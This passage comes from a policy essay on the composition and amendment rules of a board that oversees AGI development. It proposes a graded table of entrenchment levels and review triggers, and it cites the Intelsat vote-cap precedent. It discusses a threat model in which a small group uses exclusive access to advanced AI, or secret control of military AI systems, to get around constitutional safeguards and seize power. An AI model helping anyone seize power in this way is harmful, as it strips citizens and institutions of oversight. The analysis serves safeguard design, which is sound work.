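The last objection is that whoever controls AGI may not need to care about boards. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report by Davidson and colleagues, exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A government could have a model search every statute for a way around the counter-rules and draft the bill the same day. The board should have the same model and use it first to find weaknesses in its own rules and report them to the legislature.

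Equal access helps only while both sides depend on the same institutions. A group with secret control over the military's AI systems could ignore a court order as easily as a statute. The board therefore has to act earlier, by refusing the training runs and permissions that would give anyone such an advantage. The objection is right that legal rules will not restrain an actor who already has overwhelming power, but this makes the board's composition before that point more important.

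### A graded design

The rules an attacker would most like to change should be the hardest to change, and those most likely to be wrong should be easier to change.

| Rule | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|
| No change ends a member's term or takes effect before the next election; institutions share new seats equally | Consent of all three institutions and two-thirds of the legislature |
| Nine seats, three selectors, nine-year terms, six votes for approval | Consent of two institutions and two-thirds of the legislature |
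| Computing thresholds and the list of steps that need approval | Six board members to loosen them, five to tighten them |
| Procedure, staffing and outside advice | Five board members |

The requirements in the right-hand column also belong in the top level, because otherwise a government would change them first. A country that can use only an ordinary statute can't bind a later legislature to the top two rows, so it should rely more on split keys, staged funding and other countries' votes.

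A government that controlled one of the three institutions and just over half of the legislature couldn't change the rules in either of the top two rows. One with two-thirds of the legislature and the support of two institutions could change the rules in the second row but not the first. It could enlarge the board, but only after an election and by giving the academy an equal share of the new seats. A government that controlled all three institutions could change any of the rules, however the board's nine seats were arranged.

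The second row needs a review date because nobody yet knows whether nine is the right number. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that a permanent one must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI seems too late because, under the same plan, the project is expected to go on to build superintelligence. A review two years after the board's first meeting would be safer, with another whenever AI reaches an ability the board has named in advance. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a similar trigger for an international convention, during which the United States would pause its most advanced development for a month.

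If the review fails, the board should continue under the old rules until the reviewers adopt new ones, even though this favours whoever likes the old rules. If the board expired instead, anyone who wanted no board could end it by refusing to agree.

Intelsat's members managed to review how votes were divided among them. The 1964 agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent agreements. The talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The United States could have tried to keep its majority, but it accepted a cap of 40 percent of the votes, as it had expected it would have to. A country that already had AGI would be giving up far more than a majority on a satellite committee, so there is a strong reason to hold the first review of an AGI board's composition before anyone has AGI.
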